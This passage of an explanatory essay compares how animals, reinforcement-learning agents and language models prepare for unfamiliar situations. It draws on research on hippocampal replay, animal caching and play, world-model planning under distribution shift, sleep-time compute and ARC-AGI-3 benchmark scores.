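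A study of people supports the idea that the role of replay depends on the task. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After they learned the result, they mostly replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. Replay could therefore support planning at some times and preserve memories at others. For rodents, though, a 2025 review, *Awake replay*, found only marginal evidence that replay guides decisions as the animals make them. It favours the view that replay lets animals learn offline from simulated experience and use the results later. For AI agents, this would be called background planning rather than decision-time planning.

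### Choosing what to replay

A theory that two Princeton researchers published in 2018 explains how replay could be useful even when it shows neither the recent past nor the next choice. It treats each replayed step as an update to the animal's value function, its estimates of future reward. An animal can't update everything, so it should choose the updates that will earn it the most:

utility of an update = gain × need.

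Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from each visit to a place because the update improves its choice there. Need is the number of future visits it expects to make to that place, with earlier visits counting for more.

Suppose a rat expects to pass a junction ten more times, and an update would lead it to a turn worth two more food pellets each time. The update is worth 20 pellets, ignoring the discount for later visits. At a junction the rat expects to pass once, an update that gains eight pellets is worth eight. If the rat already takes the best turn at a third junction, an update that leaves its choice unchanged is worth nothing, even if the rat passes it a hundred times.

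The formula predicts that replay will run backwards from an unexpected reward, because gain is highest for the steps that led to it, and forwards before a run, because need is highest for the places ahead. Recordings of rats on straight tracks show this pattern. Simulated agents that chose replays by the formula also learned routes faster than agents that replayed steps at random or not at all.

As with Ho and colleagues' formula, an unlikely emergency is worth preparing for only if the stakes are high. If the rat expects a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing it, preparing for it must gain more than 20,000 pellets to be worth more than preparing for the first junction. The simulated agents also replayed only individual steps they had actually taken. Joining these steps can produce Gupta's shortcut, but not a step whose effects the agent cannot infer.

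Some results don't fit the theory well. Gillespie's rats kept replaying an old goal for at least two more rounds. Once a rat has learned that an arm no longer gives a reward, replaying it should have no gain because it wouldn't change the rat's choices, unless the memory fades in the meantime. In a 2019 experiment, rats deprived of either food or water went more often to whichever they lacked, but their replay shifted towards the other. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require calculating future reward. It proposes that the animal's current context brings back associated memories, and applies this to rats that replayed an arm of a maze they hadn't visited that day.

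Other recent recordings suggest that replay is less like a complete mental journey than early studies implied. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2025) recorded bats that flew through a 200-metre tunnel and found that each replay covered only about 6% of it. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* that replay in rats follows a rule of self-avoidance, which could make it turn towards places the animal is not coming from, even if the animal has no plan to go there.

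The best evidence that replay affects later behaviour comes from rats learning a more efficient route by trial and error. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that replays depicted the efficient path before the rats used it, and concludes that such replays are necessary for the new behaviour to become stable. This suggests that replay helps animals improve at a task they are already practising.

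Evidence that simulation helps in a new situation is more theoretical. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre describes a theory, from work led by Jacob Bakermans, that the hippocampus combines familiar elements, such as the direction and distance to a landmark, into a representation of a new place. Simulated agents that did this behaved optimally in new environments without further learning. In animal recordings, replay from a newly found landmark was followed by new place-cell activity at distant locations, and this activity moved with the landmark. The recordings support the idea that brains build such representations, but only the simulations show that doing so helps in a new place. Replay may not be needed for some new routes, since *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals without a working hippocampus could still take new routes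 to a goal that stayed in the same place.

### Saving food and tools for later

Some animals prepare for the future in ways that researchers can see without recording from the brain. Raby and colleagues (2007) tested western scrub jays, birds that hide food and return for it later. For six days, each jay spent alternate mornings in one of two compartments at opposite ends of its cage, only one of which ever had breakfast. In the evenings it could eat powdered pine nuts, which it couldn't store. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole nuts and put a tray for hiding them in each compartment. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast. The researchers counted only this first opportunity, so the jays could not have learned from earlier rewards for hiding nuts there.

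The jays might still have been following a learned association. If a compartment reminded them of being hungry, and hunger makes jays store food, they would hide more there without thinking about the next morning. Raby and colleagues tried to rule this out by serving peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog kibble in the other, so that the jays would associate neither with hunger. When the jays could hide both foods, they put more of each in the compartment where it was usually missing. But they could have been following a simple tendency to store a food wherever it has been scarce, which depends only on past experience.

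In 2021, Amodio and colleagues published a test designed to separate that tendency from planning in Eurasian jays, a related species. The two explanations predicted different patterns of hiding food. The jays' behaviour fitted neither prediction, and was best described as spreading food evenly across the available places. This doesn't disprove the earlier result in scrub jays, but it weakens the case for planning.

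Experiments with tools test for planning that a bird's food-storing instincts wouldn't explain. Mulcahy and Call (2006) let bonobos and orangutans choose from suitable and unsuitable tools for getting food out of a device they couldn't yet reach. The apes then had to leave the room, wait an hour and bring the right tool back. They often did, and in a later test two of them did so after a night's delay. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token for food. When later offered a tray of objects, the ravens chose the stone or token up to 17 hours before they could use it, and often preferred it to a small piece of food they could eat at once.

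Critics replied that the useful object had already been paired with food, so the animals may have chosen it because they had come to value it. Johan Lind (2018) simulated learners that could form such associations but could not picture the future. They reproduced much of the behaviour of the ravens and apes, including passing up the small reward. Choosing the right tool is therefore not enough to demonstrate foresight, although the real animals may still have had it.

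Even if these animals were planning, most of them were preparing for a familiar situation to return. The ravens' box worked as it had before, and the apes' device hadn't changed. Such experiments test whether an expected future guides behaviour, but not whether expecting one future helps an animal cope with a different one. An experiment that changed the box during the delay could test this.

### Play as training for the unexpected

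Play might prepare animals for surprises more directly, because it gives them real experience and doesn't depend on their ability to imagine. A common explanation is that play trains particular skills, such as fighting or hunting. In *Mammalian Play: Training for the Unexpected*, Marek Spinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff (2001) proposed that it also teaches animals to recover when they lose control. Playing animals often put themselves at a disadvantage by rolling onto their backs, making exaggerated leaps or letting a weaker partner win. They then have to regain their balance or escape. Doing this often and in different ways may teach them to move more flexibly and stay calm when something goes wrong.

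This resembles the varied simulator practice that helped pilots, except that the animals create the surprises themselves. The claim about animals is also stronger, because the pilots had a clear advantage only on problems that shared principles with their practice. A young animal that has fallen in many ways may be better prepared for a new kind of fall but no better prepared for a new predator.

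Lynda Sharpe's research on wild meerkats in the Kalahari (2005) counts against the idea that play improves fighting. Meerkats that won serious fights as adults had not play-fought more when they were young than those that lost, and practice didn't make young meerkats better at winning play fights. The findings are less relevant to the hypothesis of Spinka and colleagues, since winning a fight is different from recovering after an accident. They are still a reason not to assume that an activity prepares an animal for others that resemble it.

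The evidence that play helps animals is harder to interpret. Robert and Johanna Fagen followed brown bear cubs in Alaska and found that those that played more were more likely to survive. They studied only a few cubs, and healthy cubs may have more energy for play, although the Fagens tried to account for differences in condition. The cubs may also have survived because of strength or social bonds, so their survival doesn't show that play helped them cope with unfamiliar situations.

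Laboratory rats provide a better test. Rats raised alone are slow to get used to new objects. In 1978, Dorothy Einon and colleagues reported that an hour a day with a playful young rat largely prevented this, while an hour with a rat drugged so that it wouldn't play did not. But the comparison was with rats that had almost no social life, so the study shows the harm of growing up without play more clearly than any benefit of playing more. The drugged companions may also have been abnormal in other ways.

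## Planning with learned models in reinforcement learning

Researchers can switch off an artificial agent's planning, run the agent again and compare the scores. They can also replace its learned world model with a perfect one to find out how many of its mistakes come from the learned model. Such comparisons are rarely possible with people or animals. For example, researchers can't easily stop a rat from simulating routes without disturbing the rest of its brain.

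### Learning from imagined steps

The classic example of background planning is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1991. A Dyna agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. It repeats four steps:

1. Act: take an action *a* in the real situation *s*, and observe the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′.
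2. Learn from the real step: move *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.
3. Update the world model, so that it predicts *r* and *s*′ for action *a* in situation *s*.
4. Imagine: pick a remembered situation and an action, ask the world model what would follow, and update *Q* as in step 2. Do this several times before acting again.

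The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent finds food worth 10 points at the end of a corridor five steps long. Finding the food teaches it only the value of the last step. If it then imagines the other four steps, working backwards from the food, it can learn that they are worth 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6 without walking the corridor again. Replay in rats also tends to run backwards from an unexpected reward. But the agent learns from imagined steps as if they were real, so an agent with an inaccurate model practises for events that can't happen.

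MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari video games, combines background planning with decision-time planning. Its learned model has three parts. The first turns what the agent sees into an internal summary. The second takes a summary and an action, and predicts the reward and the next summary. The third estimates which actions look promising (the policy) and how much reward will follow (the value function). The model learns to predict only the rewards, values and choices that matter for playing well, not what the next screen will look like.

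Before each move, MuZero runs a number of simulations. Each one starts from the present situation and follows imagined actions until it reaches one that the search hasn't tried. The model predicts the result, the value function estimates the reward from there on, and the search adds this estimate to the average for every action along the path. To decide which action to explore next, the search gives each a score:

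score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + 1.25 × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the action's average result on a scale from 0 to 1, *P*(*a*) is the probability that the policy gives it, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all actions. The full formula has another term, which is tiny in searches of the usual size. Suppose the search has tried one action eight times, with an average of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.7, and another action once, with an average of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.3. The first scores 0.89 and the second 1.06, so the search explores the second, whose average is slightly lower but less certain.

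After the last simulation, MuZero tends to choose the action that the search tried most often. It also trains its policy to imitate the search, so that the policy would make a similar choice next time even without searching.

### Switching the search off

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each use of MuZero's search contributes to its performance. They compared full MuZero with versions that used the search for only some purposes, on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks controlling a simulated body. In the table, an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

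| Search trains the policy | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| One step ahead only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Searching during training added about 44 points, compared with about 10 for searching during the test. Search improved training by giving the policy better examples to imitate and by leading the agent into more instructive situations. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go.

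These results favour planning in advance over planning on the spot, but each agent faced the same kind of task in the test as in training. Without search in the test, agents also scored far below the median on two tasks, with 33 at swinging up and balancing a double pendulum and 56 at Go, compared with 88 to 100 on the other six.

An agent may still plan when its explicit search is switched off. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that has no separate world model or search procedure. They could tell from the activity inside its network which way it would later push each box. These internal plans changed when a route turned out to be blocked, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering them. The agent had learned to plan simply because planning helped it solve puzzles. Hamrick and colleagues'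 figures therefore measure the value of explicit search, which may be less than the value of planning as a whole.

### Search in unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues studied whether planning helps in new situations by training agents to play the simplified Pacman on 5, 10 or 100 mazes generated by a computer program. They then tested the agents on new mazes from the same program and on a hand-made maze with a different style of layout. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply beyond that.

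Searching with a perfect simulator of the game helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. At 3,125 simulations, scores began to fall even with the simulator. Hamrick and colleagues had expected planning with a good model to improve performance in new situations. They concluded that planning can make up for a small distribution shift but can't produce strong generalisation on its own.

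#### Errors that grow with each step

More search can hurt partly because a longer simulation gives the model more chances to go wrong. Suppose each imagined step is right with probability *q*, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake. Then all *n* steps are right with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that each step is right | Two steps right | Twenty steps right |
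|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 96% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 1% |

A model that predicts each step correctly four times out of five can still be useful for planning two steps ahead, but it is almost useless for planning twenty, because errors accumulate. In practice, some errors don't affect which action is best, while others make the next prediction worse because the model has to continue from an imagined situation unlike any in its training data. Agents can limit the damage by taking one action, observing the result and planning again.

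A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much reward an agent can lose by trusting its model. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and *R* at each step. Let ε be the model's largest error, meaning that for any situation and action, the probability it gives to any set of outcomes is off by at most ε. Let *V* be the total discounted reward that a policy really earns from some situation, and let *V̂* be the total that the model predicts. Then

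|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ γε*R* / (1 − γ)².

The proof is short. Let *D* be the largest gap between *V* and *V̂* in any situation. Part of the gap arises because the model may be wrong about the next situation. This adds at most ε times *R*/(1 − γ), the largest total reward possible. The rest arises because the model's predictions from the next situation onwards may also be off, by at most *D*. Both parts lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies them:

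*D* ≤ γε*R*/(1 − γ) + γ*D*.

Moving γ*D* to the left side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. An agent that chooses the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the lemma's bound, because the model's estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the policy that is actually best.

With an ε of 0.02 and a γ of 0.9, the agent can lose at most 3.6*R* out of a possible 10*R*, or 36%. With a γ of 0.99, which makes the distant future matter much more, the limit is 396*R*. This guarantees nothing, because the agent can't lose more than 100*R*. Unfamiliar situations add another problem. ε is the model's largest error in any situation, so testing the model only on situations like those in its training data can't establish how large ε is.

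The lemma describes the worst case, and an inaccurate model can still lead to good choices. If Cleo's map showed every road as twice its real length, she would still choose the North Bridge when only the Middle Bridge was closed. Alver and Precup make this precise by asking whether two policies rank in the same order in the model as in the real environment. They compare a policy improved by one round of planning with one produced by planning until the policy stops changing. They prove that when the order in the model is wrong, the policy with less planning does at least as well in reality. How much an agent should plan therefore depends on how well it can compare the available options using its model, which is hard to know in a new situation.

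### What a model adds

Errors in the world model can't explain why scores also fell with a perfect simulator. The simulator predicts every step correctly, but a search has to stop somewhere, and it then relies on the value function to estimate the value of the position it has reached. Hamrick and colleagues showed how badly this can fail when they replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, looking at the result of each and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy without any search.

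The likely reason is that the value function is least accurate for actions the agent seldom takes. Suppose an agent's usual action is worth 8 points, and its estimate of that value is accurate. The four other actions are worth 5 points each, but the agent's estimates of them are off by as much as 5 in either direction. If it estimates just one of them at 9, it will choose that one. The more actions an agent considers, the more likely it is to badly overrate one.

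To search in a new situation, an agent needs a value function or policy that works there. But an agent that has one could simply follow it, so it is unclear what the world model adds.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) offers one reason planning with a learned model can help in unfamiliar situations. The rules of a world can be easier to carry over than the values of its situations. In any maze, stepping into a free cell moves the agent there and stepping into a wall does nothing, but whether it is good to go right depends on the whole layout. An agent can learn the rules in some mazes and use them to work out values in others. Young and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent can rule out more wrong value functions with the same data if it first uses the data to learn a model. This advantage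 disappears if the world has no regularities, because what the agent learns about one step then doesn't help it predict any other.

They tested this in a three-by-three grid with a goal in one corner. All agents received data on every possible move in layouts with one wall, and varying amounts of data from test layouts with two walls. One agent learned its values directly from this data. The others used it to train a world model, then learned from imagined journeys of one or ten steps, starting from situations in the data. An agent succeeded on a layout if, in every cell, most of its training runs led to the right choice.

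| Data from the two-wall layouts | Stored experience | One imagined step | Ten imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The third row is good evidence that imagined practice helps. The model could correctly predict the rest of a path from a single cell of an unfamiliar maze, and the agent learned from journeys it had never made. The last row shows a limit of planning in advance. The agents could not prepare for a layout if no imagined journey began there, even though the model might have predicted it well. Young and colleagues point out that an agent using the same model when it had to act could have planned a response to the new layout.

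In larger tests, agents learned to navigate random mazes and to switch on all the buttons in a grid. Agents using a simple learned model did better than agents using stored experience in the more complex versions of both tasks. In an open grid, where the agent had to memorise the effect of each move separately, those using the model did worse than those using stored experience as the grid grew.

In some of the hardest versions of another task, agents with a learned model surprisingly did better than agents with a perfect one. The agent had to choose actions in exactly the right order to make signals reach the ends of several pipes at once, and it received no reward otherwise. The learned model wrongly predicted some reward for getting most of the signals to arrive, which let the agent improve little by little. Errors in imagined practice can therefore sometimes help, although Young and colleagues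 warn that smoothing out rewards in this way would surely do harm in other tasks.

### Planning that helped in new worlds

Two studies changed how agents plan and found clear gains in unfamiliar settings. In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) built an agent that considers only a few objects at each imagined step. The agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid without stepping into lava. In training, the route always ran between the left and right edges, and lava filled about 35% of the cells where it could appear. In the test, the route ran between the top and bottom edges, and lava filled between 25% and 55% of those cells. Every episode had a new layout.

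The agent that could attend to only eight of the 64 cells at a time did best at every level of difficulty. It clearly beat a similar planner that had to attend to the whole grid, although the two had done equally well in training. Ignoring most of the grid helps because cells the agent doesn't look at can't cause errors in its imagined steps. People also simplify a maze before they plan a route through it, but they risk leaving out an obstacle that matters later. This agent reduces that risk by choosing again at each step which cells to attend to.

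A version of Dyna that used a perfect model to generate its imagined steps did no better in the new worlds than agents that didn't plan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Dyna imagines steps only from places like those the agent has already visited, so it gets better at the training task. This fits Young and colleagues' finding that imagined practice failed when it never started in the new layouts.

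In the experiment's new worlds, the search did significantly better when it chose branches at random than when it used the value function to choose them. An agent may therefore benefit from a model that works in new situations even when its value function doesn't, provided the value function doesn't direct the search. Random search may be practical only in small worlds, where it has a fair chance of finding the goal. The task was also easy to perceive, because the agent received the grid as a list of cells and didn't have to recognise lava in a picture.

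*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) examines planners that use a generative model to propose intermediate targets on the way to a final goal. One unreachable target can ruin a whole plan. In one test game, the agent has to find a sword and a shield before facing a monster, and it can't put either down. The model sometimes proposes situations that can never occur in the game, which made up about 3% of proposals in one agent. Another 5% or so were situations that had been possible earlier but no longer were, such as being without the sword after picking it up.

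The remedy is a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach each target. After every real step from *s* to *s*′, it updates its estimate *D* for a target *g*:

*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*).

The estimate is 0 when the agent has reached the target and infinite when the game has ended without the agent reaching it. For an impossible target, the updates keep adding steps, so the estimate grows large enough for the agent to reject the target. To learn this, the network has to train on impossible targets as well as real ones. So half of its training examples paired a situation with a target from the same episode, a quarter used targets from other episodes, and a quarter used targets that the generative model had generated.

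The agents trained on 50 versions of the game and then faced new ones, some with more lava traps than in training and some with fewer. With the extra network, two decision-time planners made fewer plans with impossible stages and succeeded more often in the new versions. A Dyna agent also improved, but Zhao and colleagues report that gain for the training versions, so it doesn't show that better background planning helps in new ones.

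An agent that rejects a target still needs a sensible alternative, such as proposing another target or exploring. The method also can't find good targets that the generative model never produces.

### Randomised practice

Engineers often prepare robots for the real world by varying the simulation they train in. This is called domain randomisation. At the start of each practice run, the simulator picks new values for settings such as friction, weight, lighting and the colours of walls. If ξ stands for one complete choice of settings and *J*(π, ξ) for the reward that policy π earns under it, training looks for the policy with the highest average,

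E<sub>ξ</sub>[*J*(π, ξ)],

instead of the one that does best in a single simulation. As in the airline pilots' varied practice, the policy can't rely on any detail that keeps changing. If the randomised settings vary widely enough, the real world may be just one more variation, as it was for the flying robot CAD2RL.

Randomisation can also prepare an agent for combinations that nobody thought of. Suppose Cleo gets a better map and imagines 1,000 journeys, with each of the three bridges independently closed on 10% of them. The Middle and North Bridges will both be closed on about ten journeys, even though nobody wrote that scenario. Combinations of many unlikely events will still be too rare for her to learn much about them.

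Somebody has to choose what to vary and how widely. If only the traffic varied in Cleo's map, she could practise forever without meeting a closed bridge. Varying too much can also be a problem, since a policy that does fairly well under all conditions may do worse under ordinary ones than a policy trained for them. A robot that has practised on ice may walk too cautiously on carpet. One way to reduce this problem is to let the policy infer the conditions from what happens in its first few steps and then adapt.

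Domain randomisation, which trains an agent in many random variations of a simulated environment, prepares it in advance without requiring a learned world model, because engineers usually write the simulator themselves. In Hamrick and colleagues' maze tests, search with a perfect simulator helped most when agents had trained on few mazes, so search was partly making up for a lack of varied practice.

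### World models under distribution shift in 2026

Research published in 2026 mostly supports Hamrick and colleagues' conclusion that planning alone is not enough, though it used newer world models and different tasks. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on Push-T, a task in which an agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position. All three were trained on the same recordings of expert behaviour. The researchers then changed one feature at a time without training the models further.

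| What changed | Success of LeWorldModel | Success of PLDM | Success of DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

For two of the models, changing the background colour hurt performance more than changing the block's shape, even though the colour doesn't affect how to push the block and few people would think of it as a new task. Randomising colours in training might fix this, but the experiment didn't test it. Maes and colleagues also found that the size of a model's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether a plan would fail. An agent that monitored only its prediction errors could therefore miss many situations in which it should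 stop.

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the goal but not the appearance of the objects. Each task combines positions and movements from the training data in ways that are rare there. In one, a model trained on recordings of experts pushing a block must help an agent reach a place while avoiding the block. This only requires moving around in a familiar space, but the model performed poorly. Nam and colleagues tested five world models of different designs and found broad failures.

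Nam and colleagues trace part of the problem to how predictably the experts behave. An expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next moment well by learning "the agent moves towards the block" and ignoring which action the agent takes. Someone who has only watched cars turn right at a junction can likewise predict that the next car will turn right without learning what a steering wheel does. Nam and colleagues tested this by giving the models different actions in the same situation. The predictions changed less in situations where the experts had behaved most predictably. Recordings of good behaviour therefore prepare a model poorly for a new goal if they never show what other actions would do. Changing the colours and textures in the simulator wouldn't fix this, because the data also need more varied behaviour.

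To separate perception errors from prediction errors, Nam and colleagues gave some models the exact positions of all objects. Planning then worked as well as before, or better, in new tasks that only involved moving through free space. It got worse in tasks that required touching or moving objects, where prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as in the original task. Moving through free space follows the same simple rule everywhere, so a model can reuse what it has learned. But the effect of a push depends on exactly where and how the agent touches the object, so new combinations are much harder to predict.

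These benchmarks are designed to expose failures, and they test models trained on data from a single task. Larger models with broader training might do better. Still, the results show that a planner can fail even on new combinations of familiar things, the mildest of the four kinds of novelty described at the start.

Results are more encouraging for agents that keep training their world model after conditions change. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a model that is updated while the agent acts. When the agent's movements in a maze began to have different effects, planning with the original model failed, but the updated model let the agent reach its goal again. The updates also improved planning when shapes, colours or the layout of the maze changed. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) continues training for longer. Its model first learned from 3,000 episodes in the original environment, then from up to 500 in one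 with altered dynamics. In the altered environment, planning worked better with this model than with the same model without the extra training.

These gains don't contradict the 2020 conclusion, which was about agents that had to cope without further training. They suggest that a learned model can help in a new situation even when its first predictions are wrong, because the agent can correct the model and plan again, as Cleo could once she learned that a bridge can close. But the agent needs some experience of the new conditions before its mistakes have serious consequences.

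## Language models: thinking in advance and thinking on the spot

People prepare for emergencies partly because they think slowly and think worse under stress. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, has neither problem in the same form. It can write thousands of words of analysis when a problem arises, and it has no startle reflex to interrupt it. If it can work out what to do then, as Ben did at the bridge, developers may have little reason to make it prepare.

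### Thinking before the question arrives

Many AI systems hold material that users will later ask about, such as documents or a company's code, but do nothing with it between questions. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model use that time to prepare. They gave it the material and told it to draw inferences, guess what users might ask and write down any results that could help. It could rewrite its notes up to ten times. When the question came, the model received the notes instead of the original material.

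A language model normally works out its answer from the question and the context together, using many tokens, the chunks of text in which it reads and writes. With sleep-time compute, the model first turns the context into notes, then answers from the question and the notes using far fewer tokens.

To test this, Lin and colleagues held back the question at the end of mathematics problems. One set contained 7,500 school-level word problems. The other contained 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. In one AIME problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack of *n*. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The model sees that much in advance. Later it sees the question: for how many values of *n* up to 2,024 can Bob be sure of winning?

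A model with time to spare can work upwards from small stacks. With one counter, Alice takes it and wins. With two, she has to leave one for Bob, so Bob wins. With three, she takes one and leaves Bob the losing stack of two, and with four she takes them all. With five, she must leave either four or one, and Bob wins from both. The pattern repeats, so Bob wins whenever dividing *n* by five leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. Once it has written down that rule, the model only has to count. It finds 404 values with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, so the answer is 809.

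If the question had changed the game so that whoever takes the last counter loses, Bob would win at 1, 3, 6 and 8. The stored rule would give wrong answers, but working upwards from small stacks would still work.

With notes, the models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More advance thinking raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the AIME problems, with a similar number of tokens used after the question arrived. The same notes can also be used for several questions. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it.

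The advantage depended on the model having little time to reason later. On the school problems, models that could reason at length after seeing the question did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. OpenAI's o1, one of four reasoning models that took the AIME problems, gained little from the notes. Lin and colleagues also tested an agent on 33 real programming tasks, scoring it on whether it changed the right files. Exploring the code in advance cut later token use by up to a third when the token budget was small, but the unprepared agent did better when the budget was large. The prepared agent had looked at more files and tended to edit more of them, including some it should have left alone.

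#### Predictable and unpredictable questions

Lin and colleagues also found that the notes helped more with school-level questions that were more predictable from the context. They measured predictability by the probability another language model gave each question's wording after reading the context, and sorted the problems into five groups by this measure.

One of the most predictable questions is how many grapes a field's owner can pick in two years, which follows a description of the field, its yield and its yearly harvest. In one of the least predictable, Isabella and Pavel have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. They take 19 minutes to reach the library, 11 more to reach the park, and then twice as long as they have walked so far to reach the mall. A model can work out in advance that this takes 90 minutes and leaves 109. The final question includes a new detail, that they wasted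 48 minutes getting coffee before they set out. No model could have foreseen this, but one that has already worked out the 109 minutes only has to subtract 48 to get the answer, 61.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that predictable questions in this test were also simpler, so simplicity may explain part of the trend. Even the coffee question is far easier to foresee than anything in a transformative change, because it concerns material the model has already processed and requires a kind of sum it has done many times. If the benefit shrinks over such a small range of predictability, it may be very small for kinds of questions nobody expected.

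Wrong guesses do little harm here, however. Suppose notes take 4,000 tokens to write and save 200 tokens on each question they help with. If tokens used while answering are priced ten times higher than those used in advance, the notes save the equivalent of 2,000 tokens per question and break even after two. If they help with only one question in ten, they break even after about twenty. Ada's plan sent her to a closed bridge, but a useless note only wastes some computation and may distract the model a little.

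#### Storing the work in memory

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, moved the advance work from written notes into the model's internal memory. Language models usually keep recent text in a store that they can look back at, which takes more computing resources as the text grows. Lee and colleagues emptied this store at intervals. Each time, before they emptied it, the model went over the text several times without new input, updating a fixed-size memory on each pass. The model then had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

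In one test, the model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones and had to give the first digit of each after a fixed rule had transformed it 32 times. With a single pass over the text, it was right about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four to more than 30%. Extra passes generally helped more on harder problems. On school-style mathematics problems that needed six arithmetic operations and were padded with irrelevant facts, one model's accuracy rose from 42% with one pass to 62% with four.

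On those mathematics problems, the model read the question first, so it could use the question while processing what followed. In another test, closer to preparing for the unknown, the model read a shuffled list of links joining up to 75 points in a ring, and only then received the starting point and the number of links to follow. Extra passes helped here too, and within the training budget only the model with four passes began to learn questions that required following 16 links. Thinking in advance can therefore help even when the question comes later. But the model had trained on many questions of exactly this form, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking in advance would help with a new form. The extra passes also increase the computation needed for training, roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

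### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the opposite approach, in which a system has to work out something unfamiliar on the spot. It consists of 135 simple video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers kept the games unfamiliar by leaving out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and by comparing the games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too alike. The foundation keeps 110 of the games secret and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

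The score for each level is calculated by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the system needs, then squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking time doesn't affect the score. The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, by which it means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it the first time they saw it.

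In March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5% on the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The changes contain no knowledge of the games, so they don't amount to coaching. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts settings that are available to all users and were not developed for the test.

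ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the September version of Astra at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

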